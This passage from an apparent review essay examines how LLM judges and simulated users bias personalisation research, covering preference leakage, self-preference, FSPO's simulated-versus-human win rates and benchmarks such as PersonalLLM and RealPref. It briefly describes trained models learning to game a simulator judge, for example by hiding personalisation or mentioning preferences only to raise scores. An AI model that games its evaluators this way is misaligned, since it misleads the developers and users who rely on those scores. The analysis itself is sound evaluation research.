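Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes against the general tendency to reward visible personalisation. It named attributes in only 5% of its answers and rated answers that named them 0.39 points lower than answers that did not. This still fits the correlation, since Claude ranked last on both measures. A model trained and tested with Claude as its simulator might learn to hide its personalisation and score well for doing so, even though this made no difference to the annotators. GPT-5.4 was much closer to people here, with a difference of −0.07, but it overrated personalised answers by slightly more than Claude did, so a simulator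 without this bias can still inflate the score.

The annotators were crowdworkers who judged on behalf of strangers. Some users may like an assistant to mention that it remembers their asthma, and others may find it creepy, but the average judgment of three outsiders can't distinguish between these users. Zhang, Liu and August acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. Their experiment shows that models tend to write in the way they prefer when judging, but it doesn't show how much of this a second model would pick up in training, because they did not train an assistant on any of the models' preferences.

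### Writing like the simulator

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained general assistants, without personalisation, and tested them using the same models that had generated their training data. They define preference leakage as the inflation of a score when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data.

Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each teacher's answers. They then compared the three resulting students in pairs on two public benchmarks, with the teachers as judges.

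On one of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons. Gemini, judging the same two students, preferred GPT-4o's in only 36.8%, so each teacher rated its own student higher. From such results, the paper calculates a leakage score, which measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student lies above the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. The score for this pair is 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the number of percentage points by which the win rate changes when one judge replaces the other, which is 18.3 here.

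Li, Sun and colleagues then varied how the data generator and the judge were related. The scores below are for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Relation of generator to judge | Set-up | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash generate and judge | 23.6% |
| Generator derived from the judge, same prompts | The students write the data for new students | 19.3% |
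| Generator derived from the judge, different prompts | As above, with other prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge | 2.8% |

Most of the bias survived a second generation of training, even though the new students were not trained on any of the judge's answers. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly reports that a judge model trained on GPT-4's labels ranked GPT-4's answers too highly. Using a different judge from the same family reduced the leakage considerably. The figure for the older series may be low partly because those judges are weaker and less consistent, although the paper attributes it to differences in design and training data.

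The size of the effect also depends on which two teachers are compared. The score was 16.4% for Llama 3.3 and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and larger students built on Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same pattern. A score near zero means that GPT-4o and Llama judged the two students alike, which would happen if neither was biased or if they shared a bias. Comparisons of the students by human annotators on 100 questions showed that Gemini favoured its own students the most and Llama the least, so a good part of the leakage may be specific to Gemini.

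The score depended heavily on the training method. The 23.6% comes from fine-tuning, in which a student learns to reproduce its teacher's answers. The score dropped to 5.2% in another experiment, where the researchers first fine-tuned the students on answers by people and then trained them with DPO. The teachers only picked the better of two answers for the DPO stage. Many personalised models learn from preference pairs in this way, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to them. But it may be too low for data like PERSONA's, where GPT-4 both writes the answers and chooses between them. Leakage was also greater on subjective questions than on mathematical ones, and judging which of two good answers suits a particular person is highly subjective.

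Li, Sun and colleagues replaced between 30% and 90% of the teacher's answers with answers by people or by a variety of other models. The leakage score fell roughly in proportion to the teacher's remaining share, with no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

Recognition doesn't seem to explain why the judges favour their own students. When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as chance. But a small classifier trained for the purpose correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so each teacher does affect its student's writing in a detectable way.

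Some of that mark is style. In a later round of the experiment, another language model rewrote the students' answers to neutralise their style while keeping the content. This cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for the students of GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for those of Llama and Gemini. Removing the formatting had a similar effect, and changing individual words had a smaller one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also links the style of an answer to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers.

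Telling a judge to be impartial did not reduce its bias towards models related to GPT-4. On comparisons that people had also judged, the excess of errors in favour of those models was 17.8 points before the instruction and 18.3 after it. Correcting the judge's verdicts using a held-out set of similar examples reduced the excess to 7.3 points.

### Favouritism or poor judgment?

A judge may vote for its own bad answer only because it can't identify the answer as bad, since it got the same question wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation on four earlier studies of self-preference. When the judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement. If the judge errs only because the question is hard, it should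 vote for the replacement as often as it voted for its own answer.

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference in the earlier studies exceeded this baseline, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The baseline accounted for almost all of the self-preference in mathematics, but less of it in open-ended tasks. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B still chose its own inferior answers 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose those of other models. But other language models judged which answers were inferior on the open-ended tasks, so the control is least reliable on the kind of question that matters most for personalisation.

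This is a strong objection to many claims about narcissistic judges, but it applies less well to preference leakage. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50% but not past it. In the AlpacaEval example, the win rate for the same pair of students was above 50% with GPT-4o as judge and below 50% with Gemini, so random mistakes alone cannot explain both results.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a same-family effect after accounting for differences in answer quality. A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers because they are better, in which case other judges will prefer them too. The researchers therefore compared the support a family's answers got from a judge of that family with the support they got from the other judges. Four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged one another's answers 9,312 times, and no model judged its own.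 The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, against an average of 54.4% from the other three.

Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and 6.7 on average. Some of this might come from careless marking, since random choices pull support towards 50%. That could explain why Yi's answers had 49.7% support from Yi and 42.1% from the other judges. It would not explain why support for Gemma's answers rose from 45.9% to 54.3% when Gemma was the judge, because that rise goes past 50%. On the 248 comparisons with a clear human verdict, the effect remained as large after accounting for which answer people preferred.

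Familiarity may explain much of this preference. On average, a judge assigned words in answers from its own family about twice the probability it assigned to words in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. They call this a statistical association, not proof of a cause. They did not train any models, so their study does not replicate preference leakage, but it suggests how leakage could work. Training on a simulator's answers makes a model's writing more predictable to that simulator, which may then rate it more highly.

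Self-preference also varies widely between judges and tasks. *UDA* (2025) measured values from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models underrate their own work. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found almost none when models checked answers copied from a passage, a task that involves little subjective judgement. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges still gave related models too much credit when using written marking criteria, though two Llama models did the opposite on medical questions.

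### Habits that all simulators may share

Some biases do not depend on the model family. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a study of general models and their self-descriptions, LLM judges and people rated how verbose various models were. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of the answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A person may find a long answer concise if every sentence is useful, but an LLM judge is apparently more likely to go by the length, and a second LLM judge would probably do the same.

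Language models may also prefer machine-written text in general. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that two Llama judges strongly preferred machine-written summaries to human ones. Fine-tuning the smaller judge removed the preference entirely, and this correction relied on text from people, much as it did with the attributes.

Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, describe a related problem in training the simulated users themselves. They work on HumanLM, a Stanford project that trains language models to respond as particular people would, and they spent about a month trying to do this with synthetic data. They trained one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and computing power. The reward measured how closely the model's response matched the meaning of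 the one in the data. It rose steadily in training on the synthetic responses but barely changed in training on the real ones.

Wu and Khatua give the example of a Reddit post that asks whether social media and politics are ruining your life. A language model wrote a balanced reply when given simple instructions. When given more elaborate ones, it took a side but gave much the same reasons every time. Many of the real commenters mocked the person who posted the question. One objected that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have, and another analysed why Reddit was becoming more political.

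To find out why the rewards differed, the researchers measured the probability that Qwen3-8B, which had seen neither dataset, assigned to each response. The synthetic responses by GPT-4o-mini were about as probable as Qwen's own output, even though a different company built GPT-4o-mini. The real responses were less probable on average, and their probabilities varied far more.

This is good evidence that synthetic people are easier to predict than real ones, including for a model from another family. It is only indirect evidence about personalised assistants, because both trained models were simulators. The flat reward also doesn't prove that the second model learned nothing about people. A real comment is one of many its writer could have made, so a model might guess the writer's opinion correctly and still produce a rather different comment. The post reports a single comparison with one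 algorithm and one measure of similarity. The team later used real data, and *HumanLM* (2026) tests simulators on 216,000 responses from more than 26,000 people on sites such as Reddit, Medium and Amazon.

A personalised model also has to predict which answer a given user will like. If its users are simulated, their reactions will probably be easier to learn than real people's, and training will seem to go well. But an assistant trained only with users who agree or disagree in predictable ways hasn't been trained to respond to one who makes fun of its advice.

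## How much of a simulated gain survives when real people judge?

Singh and colleagues' personalised model beat the model it started from in 82.6% of comparisons judged by simulated users and 68.2% of those judged by people. Several other things changed between the two tests, so the drop may not be due only to training and testing on the same simulated users.

### How FSPO works

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) shows the model a user's taste through examples. The prompt lists up to eight earlier questions, each with two answers and the user's choice marked, and ends with a new question. If the user chose taking the kids to a museum over a bar crawl, the model should suggest somewhere family-friendly for a trip to Mexico.

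One round of training has three steps:

1. Pick a simulated user and put a random handful of that user's labelled pairs in the prompt.
2. Take another of the same user's pairs and adjust the model so that it favours the answer this user prefers.
3. Move on to another user.

Because the user keeps changing, the model has to learn to infer each user's taste from the examples, rather than learn just one person's. It can then adapt to a new user from a few choices, without further training.

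For the second step, Singh and colleagues mainly use IPO, a close relative of DPO. DPO always rewards a wider margin *h* between the preferred and the rejected answer. Here *h* is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO formula, with *u* now standing for the user's labelled choices. IPO instead pushes the margin towards a fixed value of 1/(2β) by minimising (*h* − 1/(2β))². Using DPO instead of IPO made little difference here, since FSPO with DPO reached 81.3%.

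In an optional step, the model writes a description of the user from the labelled choices before it answers. Singh and colleagues train this step by rewarding descriptions that are close to the simulated user's actual persona. Eight either-or choices have only 256 possible patterns, which would be too few to distinguish 1,500 personas on a fixed set of questions. At best, a description can recover the user's general tastes.

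### Making simulated users consistent

Singh and colleagues wanted training data that would also work for real people, so they borrowed an idea from robotics, where robots trained in many varied simulations are more likely to work in the real world. Their main task, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age group, region and gender. GPT-4o wrote the questions, some for everyone and some for people with a particular trait, such as questions about retirement for older people.

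To get varied answers, they had a model list different viewpoints on a question and then write an answer from each. For learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, following a recipe book or taking a class. The average similarity of answers to the same question fell from 0.94 to 0.78, where 1 means identical in meaning. Using several models to write the answers lowered it to 0.71.

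They also removed labels that depended on the order of the answers. They ran the labelling model on each pair twice, once in each order, and dropped the pair if the preferred answer changed. They applied this filter to the simulated test as well as to the training data.

The third measure changed the personas. A short description often gives no reason to prefer one answer, so the same persona might choose vegan cake recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect choices that a description didn't settle. In those cases, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a sentence to the persona to justify it. The researchers then relabelled that user's pairs using the longer description.

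They measured the effect by having GPT-4o label the same pair repeatedly for the same persona. If *p* is the share of labels that go to the first answer, the entropy of the labels is

$$H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The entropy of GPT-4o's choices is 0 when it always makes the same choice and 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when it splits evenly. Rewriting the personas cut the average entropy from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. If every pair had the average entropy, the split would have gone from 66:34 to 97:3, and the chance that two labels of the same pair agree would have risen from 55% to 94%.

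Singh and colleagues argue that the random picks also make the personas less stereotyped, because a user's preferences can then follow any pattern, not just the one a language model would predict. That seems right, but the process also produces personas with a written reason for nearly everything. One persona, a 53-year-old travel blogger, is interested in van life, prefers traditional learning methods, worries about fast food and likes dark humour in television shows, among much else. Real users have opinions that nobody has written down, and often have no firm opinion at all.

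### The two tests

In the simulated test, GPT-4o received the persona and chose between two answers, the same procedure used to label the training pairs. This makes it a matched test, although the users and questions were new. The 1,500 users were synthetic, as stated in the abstract, although Singh and colleagues call them real in one sentence.

The starting model in every case was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model.

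| Model | What it knew about the user | Simulated win rate over the starting model | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training on everyone's labels together | Nothing | 72.4% | Not tested |
| Starting model with examples in the prompt | Labelled choices | 63.2% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | Labelled choices | 62.8% | Not tested |
| FSPO | Labelled choices | 82.6% | 68.2% |
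| FSPO with the description step | Labelled choices | 90.3% | Not tested |
| Starting model with the persona in the prompt | The whole persona | 90.9% | Not tested |

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online panel, split evenly by gender and continent. Each participant first chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and FSPO used these choices as examples. The participant then compared FSPO's answers with another model's on 11 new questions. FSPO's win rate was 68.2% against the starting model and 72.3% against a model fine-tuned on the same dataset. In the first version of the paper, Singh and colleagues reported win rates of 71.2% and 72.3% with 25 participants.

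It isn't clear how the 550 judgments divide between the two comparisons. If they split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the 68.2% would extend about 5.5 points either way. So the people very probably preferred FSPO's answers, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the 14-point drop.

The abstract reports an 87% simulated win rate and a 70% human one. The 87% is an average over three tasks, but people judged only Roleplay, so comparing the two figures makes the drop look bigger than it is.

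The participants almost certainly saw plain FSPO, without the description step. Singh and colleagues' project page and paper both label the human results "FSPO", and both list the version with descriptions separately in the simulated results. The human result of 68.2% should therefore be compared with the simulated 82.6%, not the 90.3% for the version with descriptions.

Nobody knows how people would have received the version with descriptions, and there is some reason to doubt that they would have liked it. In the paper's one full example, the travel blogger asks about volunteering. The model describes her as a nature-lover who values human connection and opens its answer with "Based on your affinity for human connections". Several LLM judges overrated this sort of opening in Zhang, Liu and August's study.

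### What the drop can't tell us

FSPO's margin over 50% shrank from 32.6 points in simulation to 18.2 with people, so 56% of it survived. Simulator bias could explain the loss of the other 44%, but these figures alone don't show that it does.

However, the simulated and human tests used different users and questions, and probably different opponents. For the human study, Singh and colleagues told the starting model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO does, and matched the number of viewpoints in the two answers. They describe these controls only for the human study. If the simulated test lacked them, GPT-4o may have chosen some of FSPO's answers for their length or format, an advantage FSPO no longer had with human judges.

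People also choose less consistently than simulated users whose personas researchers have rewritten for consistency. Suppose that real users would prefer FSPO's answer in exactly 82.6% of cases, as the simulator does, but that 20% of their recorded choices flip at random because they skim, misclick or can't decide. FSPO then gets 80% of the choices it deserves, plus 20% of those it doesn't:

$$0.826\times0.8+0.174\times0.2=0.696$$

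The observed win rate would be 69.6%, close to the real result, with no simulator bias at all. In general, if *w* is the true win rate and *f* the share of choices that flip, the observed win rate is

$$w_{\text{obs}}=\tfrac12+(1-2f)\left(w-\tfrac12\right)$$

A flip rate of 22% would account for the whole drop to 68.2%.

The order filter also raises the simulated win rate relative to the human one. The simulated test leaves out pairs where GPT-4o's choice depended on the order of the responses, which are probably close calls, while human participants had to choose even when undecided. Singh and colleagues don't report how many pairs they dropped. If they dropped 30%, counting those pairs as ties would lower the simulated win rate from 82.6% to 72.8%.

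Noise alone doesn't easily explain the other human comparison, though. There is no simulated win rate for FSPO against the fine-tuned model, but the table allows a rough estimate if that model resembles the fine-tuned one listed there. In simulation, FSPO beat the starting model by odds of 4.75 to 1, and the fine-tuned model beat the starting model by 1.69 to 1. This implies that FSPO would beat the fine-tuned model by about 2.8 to 1, a win rate of 74%. With human judges, FSPO's win rate was almost the same, at 72.3%. If 20% of their choices had flipped, it should have been about 64%. One possible reason is that the fine-tuned model already wrote answers of the same length as FSPO's, so Singh and colleagues only had to change the starting model's instructions. The drop against the starting model might then have more to do with those instructions than with noise or bias. This is speculative,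 because the estimate assumes that the two fine-tuned models are alike and that odds between models combine in this way, and the paper confirms neither.

Two additional measurements would help to separate these explanations. GPT-4o could judge the same pairs of answers that the participants judged, on behalf of each participant, from a description or from the nine labelled choices. The questions, users and opponents would then be identical on both sides. The researchers could also show participants some of the pairs again after a break, in the opposite order, to measure their self-consistency, meaning how often a person's repeated judgments agree. If participants make the same choice both times in a share *a* of cases, and flips are random, then *a* = 1 − 2*f*(1 − *f*), and the win rate without noise is

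$$w=\tfrac12+\frac{w_{\text{obs}}-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{2a-1}}$$

If self-consistency is 68%, the observed 68.2% win rate corrects to 80.3%, and noise explains most of the drop. If self-consistency is 90%, the win rate corrects to only 70.3%. A large remaining gap between the corrected win rate and GPT-4o's win rate on the same pairs would be good evidence of simulator bias.

The correction has limits. Some people will remember their earlier choice, which makes them look more consistent than they are. People also change their minds mostly when two answers are about equally good, so flips aren't spread evenly. In those cases the user loses little by getting the "wrong" answer. Some of the apparent noise therefore reflects a small improvement, and correcting for it would overstate what the user gained.

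### Was the gain personal?

In the simulated test (see table), ordinary preference training, which uses no information about the user, won 72.4% of comparisons against the starting model. Its margin over 50%, 22.4 points, is more than two-thirds of FSPO's. Much of the simulated gain could therefore be general improvement that every user likes.

FSPO does use the labelled choices, at least in simulation, where its win rate rose from 65.7% with one example to 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. But the human study has no such comparison, because participants never saw answers from the model with ordinary preference training. Matching the answers' length, format and number of viewpoints removed some general differences between them, but not differences in how well they were written or how useful their suggestions were. A simple control would have been to give FSPO another participant's nine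 choices. If people had liked those answers just as much, the gain would not have come from tailoring answers to each person.

Singh and colleagues also ran FSPO on PRISM and used the model to predict new participants' preferences between two answers. It was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for preference training without user information. These preferences came from real people, so the result supports the method of learning from a few examples, but it doesn't show that training on simulated users works.

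This result is also hard to reconcile with Eldagla and colleagues' finding that, on PRISM, preferences fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than preferences fitted to a stranger. FSPO may detect tastes that their method misses, or it may have had an easier task. PRISM participants rated replies throughout a conversation, so if FSPO's examples came from the same conversation as the test pair, it could have picked up what the person wanted that day. Singh and colleagues cover the experiment in one paragraph and don't describe how they kept examples and test pairs separate.

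If the 82.8% is sound, it also limits how random people's choices can be, because no model can correctly predict 82.8% of choices if more than 17.2% of them are randomly reversed. Randomly reversing 17.2% of choices would lower the simulated 82.6% to 71.4%, which leaves about three points of the drop unexplained. However, PRISM participants rated answers to quite different questions, so their consistency may not carry over.

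### Other gains from simulated training

A simulated gain can disappear when real people judge. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which is not about personalisation, training raised an assistant's rewards from role-played users, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time.

Parveen, Kang and colleagues on Amazon's Alexa team report a more encouraging result in *Accelerating Personalization Signal Learning via Synthetic Data*. They trained a model to infer users' interests, such as a preference for environmentally responsible brands, from their conversations with an assistant. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on conversations with synthetic personas and another on real conversations with identifying details removed. On a test set of real conversations, the copy trained on synthetic data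 scored 5 percentage points higher on precision (the share of inferred interests that were right) and 8 points higher on recall (the share of interests it found). Then 115 users reviewed what this model had inferred about them and judged over 85% of it accurate.

So synthetic users can be better training material than real ones, at least when the real data are sparse. The synthetic conversations covered 31% more categories of interest and came with complete labels and an explanation for each. But an LLM judge supplied the precision scores, and the 115 users saw only the interests inferred by the model with synthetic training, so they can't confirm that it did better than the other model. The study also didn't include a test with simulated users, so it can't show how much of a simulated gain survives when real people judge. And a model that infers someone's interests well won't necessarily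 write answers they prefer.

### What users noticed and judges missed

Few researchers check their simulated results with real users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Eighteen used datasets of synthetic users and 17 used LLM judges, but only two ran studies with real users.

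Balepur and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their own system, MyScholarQA, which writes research reports for scientists. The system infers a profile from papers the user picks. When the user asks a question, it proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics. The user accepts or edits these proposals, which the researchers call actions, and the system writes the report. MyScholarQA prompts existing language models and was not trained on simulated users, so the study covers only testing, specifically whether a simulated test catches what users care about.

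For the simulated test, the researchers paired each research question from an existing benchmark with sets of papers, each set by a single first author, to stand in for users with low, medium or high expertise. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged most of the 16 measures. It rated 97.1% of the statements in MyScholarQA's profiles as accurate, and MyScholarQA's reports scored highest of six systems on three of five measures.

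Given the user's profile, the judge also chose personalised sets of actions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, depending on which model had written them. In a pilot study with an early version of the system, five computer science students liked roughly 60% of both the personalised and the generic actions. The group was very small, and the students rated actions separately while the judge compared whole sets. Still, the judge may mostly have been checking whether the actions matched the profile, which doesn't make them useful. All five students did prefer the final personalised reports to generic ones.

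In the main study, 21 computer scientists who already used research tools of this kind brought their own papers and questions to a 90-minute interview, and thought aloud while they used the system. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, actions and report passages they judged. There was no unpersonalised system for comparison, so the 73% measures satisfaction and not a gain. One of the researchers then went through all 1,044 judgments and sorted the complaints. These were the nine most common:

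| Part of the system | What users objected to | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Something true of a few papers presented as true of the user | 17.9% |
| Profile | A convention of the whole field presented as personal | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Actions | Too narrow | 43.8% |
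| Actions | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignored part of an action | 22.8% |

The second complaint is about the same kind of overgeneralisation that annotators found in profiles of chatbot users. A profile statement can be supported by the papers and still describe the person badly. Some rarer complaints would be very hard to anticipate without users, for example that a profile statement was true but unimportant, or that the user didn't trust the system to carry out an action.

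Balepur and colleagues' claim that their simulated test could not detect any of the nine problems seems too strong, because two of its measures come close to complaints in the table. One was how often an action contradicted the question, which personalised actions did more often than generic ones (with three of the four models, about 82% to 84% of personalised actions passed this check, compared with 92% to 94% of generic ones). The other was how often the report followed the actions. The simulated test therefore gave some warning, though it could not show how much users would mind.

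The researchers then tested whether LLM judges could catch the problems if told what to look for. Four judges received the same context as the user, plus a definition of the problem and six examples, and predicted whether the user had liked a given output. For every output that a user had disliked, the test included two that the same user had liked. A judge that always predicted "liked" would therefore be right two-thirds of the time, and none of the four did significantly better.

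Other judges or more training data might do better, as Balepur and colleagues acknowledge. The result also doesn't prove that the judges' verdicts were unrelated to what users wanted. A judge that flagged half of the disliked outputs and a quarter of the liked ones would also score two-thirds. But half of the outputs it flagged would be ones the user liked, so a developer who acted on its verdicts would be as likely to remove something good as to fix something bad.

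## What can a test on shared simulators still show?

Researchers can decide on a simulated user's preferences first and then check whether a method finds them. They can't do this with a real person, because they can't look up what that person wants from every possible answer. This is probably the best argument for simulated tests, because it holds even if the simulated users don't resemble real people.

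### Users with a known rule

Zollo and colleagues built their benchmark, PersonalLLM, on this principle. They took 10,402 open-ended prompts from public datasets and collected eight answers to each, from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Ten reward models then scored every answer. A simulated user *u* is a set of ten weights, one per reward model, and the user's score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

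$$R_u(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{u,b}\,\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

The weights add up to 1, so one user might have a weight of 0.7 on the third reward model and 0.3 on the eighth. The user's favourite answer is the one with the highest score.

Zollo and colleagues draw each simulated user's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has a single parameter here, α. If α is very small, almost every user has the preferences of just one of the ten reward models. If it is large, all users have nearly the same mixture of the ten. Researchers can therefore choose how much the simulated users disagree, which they can't do with people.

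Because the researchers know the rule, they can also measure a method's mistakes exactly. Suppose a method sees 20 of a user's past choices and has to pick one of the eight answers to a new question. The researchers look up the scores of its pick and of the best answer, and the difference is the method's error. They don't need a judge, and the scores contain no annotator errors. They can then vary one thing at a time, such as the number of past choices, or whether the method can learn from other users with similar tastes. Zollo and colleagues built the benchmark mainly to study learning across users, because one person's history is usually too short to learn from on its own.

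Failing this test is strong evidence against a method. PersonalLLM's simulated users are perfectly consistent, so a method that can't learn their tastes is unlikely to learn the tastes of people who contradict themselves.

Success is weaker evidence, because these simulated users may be easier to learn than people. Each user is defined by ten weights, one for each reward model. The weights add up to 1, which leaves nine unknown numbers. If a user reported scores, nine scored answers would generally be enough to work out all the weights and predict every later choice. Choices carry less information than scores, but a method still has only nine numbers to find. Nobody knows whether a person's taste can be reduced to nine numbers, and a preference that none of the ten reward models picks up can't appear in any of these users.

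Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim to depict human behaviour faithfully. They compare their benchmark, PersonalLLM, to ImageNet, an image-recognition test in which computers had to tell 120 breeds of dog apart. Few applications need that skill, but progress on ImageNet led to progress on tasks that people cared about. The analogy is only partly convincing, because ImageNet used photographs of real dogs, so a method that did well had learned something about dogs, whereas a method that does well on PersonalLLM has learned about mixtures of reward models. The general skill of learning from a few examples may transfer to people, but what the method learned about preferences may not.

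The benchmark's users disagree more than prompted personas. The most popular answer won a majority of users on only about half of the prompts, compared with roughly 90% when the researchers gave persona descriptions to a single reward model. But this compares two kinds of simulated user, so it doesn't show which of them disagrees as much as people do.

Zollo and colleagues also compared their simulated users with real people, using survey questions from the OpinionQA dataset. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the simulated users scored 0.833 against Black respondents' opinions and 0.832 against white respondents'. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored about 0.70 on both. But ada, a small and much weaker OpenAI model, scored 0.823 and 0.817, so a high score doesn't seem hard to get. Survey opinions are also quite different from preferences between chatbot answers.

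Simulated users that follow a known rule can also serve as a control in studies of real people. Eldagla and colleagues used them this way. Their method worked on simulated users, so its failure to find individual tastes in real people is less likely to be due to a flaw in the method.

### Planted preferences

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, plant known preferences in conversations instead of in a formula. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 synthetic users, each with ten preferences and three more that follow from those ten. GPT-4.1 wrote the users' past conversations, in which a user may state a preference outright, mention it in passing, only hint at it (for instance with a rhetorical question), or reveal it over several conversations by reporting good and bad experiences. The researchers pad this history with unrelated chat, up to about 247,000 tokens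 (a token is a word or part of one), then ask a question to which the preference is relevant.

Guo and colleagues call RealPref a "controlled diagnostic benchmark" and say it isn't a complete simulation of real users. It works well as a diagnostic because the researchers change one factor at a time and keep the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4, so any bias that affects all conditions equally cancels out.

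Scores fell as the history grew longer and the hints became subtler, most clearly for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They fell further when the researchers kept the length at 142,000 tokens but moved most of the unrelated chat to the end, between the preference and the question. At that length, adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's past preferences raised the scores of the two GPT-5 models about as much as more elaborate methods did. These findings don't depend on the 100 users being realistic, because a model that loses track of a synthetic user's dislike after 140,000 tokens of unrelated chat will presumably lose track of a real user's too.

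The known answers also exposed a weakness in the test. Models scored far above the 25% expected by chance on multiple-choice questions. When they judged one of the same options on its own, they scored much closer to chance, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. Guo and colleagues suspect that the models had been picking the odd one out. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong options contain it, so a model can spot the right one without knowing anything about the user.

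RealPref can't show whether people would like the answers that score well. One of its three marks is for awareness of the preference, and the marking rules are based on the assumption that a model that is aware of a preference will mention it. In Zhang, Liu and August's study, whether an answer named one of the user's attributes made little difference to people, but it did make a difference to several LLM judges. A model that follows a preference without mentioning it could therefore lose marks for an answer that a person would like just as much. Guo and colleagues only tested existing models, but a model trained on the same kind of marks could learn to mention preferences just because doing so raises its score.

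### Ranking, sizing and predicting

Most simulated tests in published research support a different sort of claim, that one method serves users better than another. A simulator can be useful for this even if its numbers are wrong, because putting methods in the right order is a separate task from estimating how much better the best one is. Predicting which method a particular person would prefer is a third task.

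Ranking is the most forgiving of the three. Let Δ*v* be the real advantage of method A over method B, and Δ*b* the simulator's bias in favour of A. If A is really better, the simulator ranks the two correctly as long as

$$\Delta v + \Delta b > 0$$

If method A is better than method B by ten points and the simulator's bias favours B by eight, the test still ranks A first, but by only two points. If A is better by one point, a two-point bias towards B reverses the order. Simulated rankings are therefore most reliable when the real differences are large and no method has had more chance than the others to learn the simulator's biases. In this respect, comparing two methods trained on the same simulator's labels is fairer than comparing a trained model with the model it started from, though the method that fits its training labels more closely may still learn more of the bias.

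An early version of this argument came from AlpacaFarm (Dubois and colleagues, 2023), a simulated environment for developing methods to train general, non-personalised assistants. It used separate simulated annotators for training and evaluation, and Dubois and colleagues checked its ranking of methods against results with human feedback. Kirk and colleagues credit it with setting an early standard for the idea that simulated judgments can approximate human ones. Comparing rankings is the right way to check a claim about ranking, but AlpacaFarm's annotators didn't represent particular users, so its success doesn't show that simulators can rank personalisation methods.

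In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested simulated users that hold whole conversations, again with general assistants rather than personalised ones. They paid 107 crowdworkers to hold 909 conversations with nine models. The workers got help with either a maths problem or writing a document, such as a letter or a blog post, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in conversations with the same assistants, and a later version of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

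The researchers sorted the maths conversations into 27 groups, one for each assistant at each of three levels of difficulty. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of these groups was 0.61. It rose to 0.77 when the simulator also received a profile of how the user interacted, including how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification.

The correlation depends heavily on what the researchers compare:

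| What is compared | Maths, no profile | Maths, with profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

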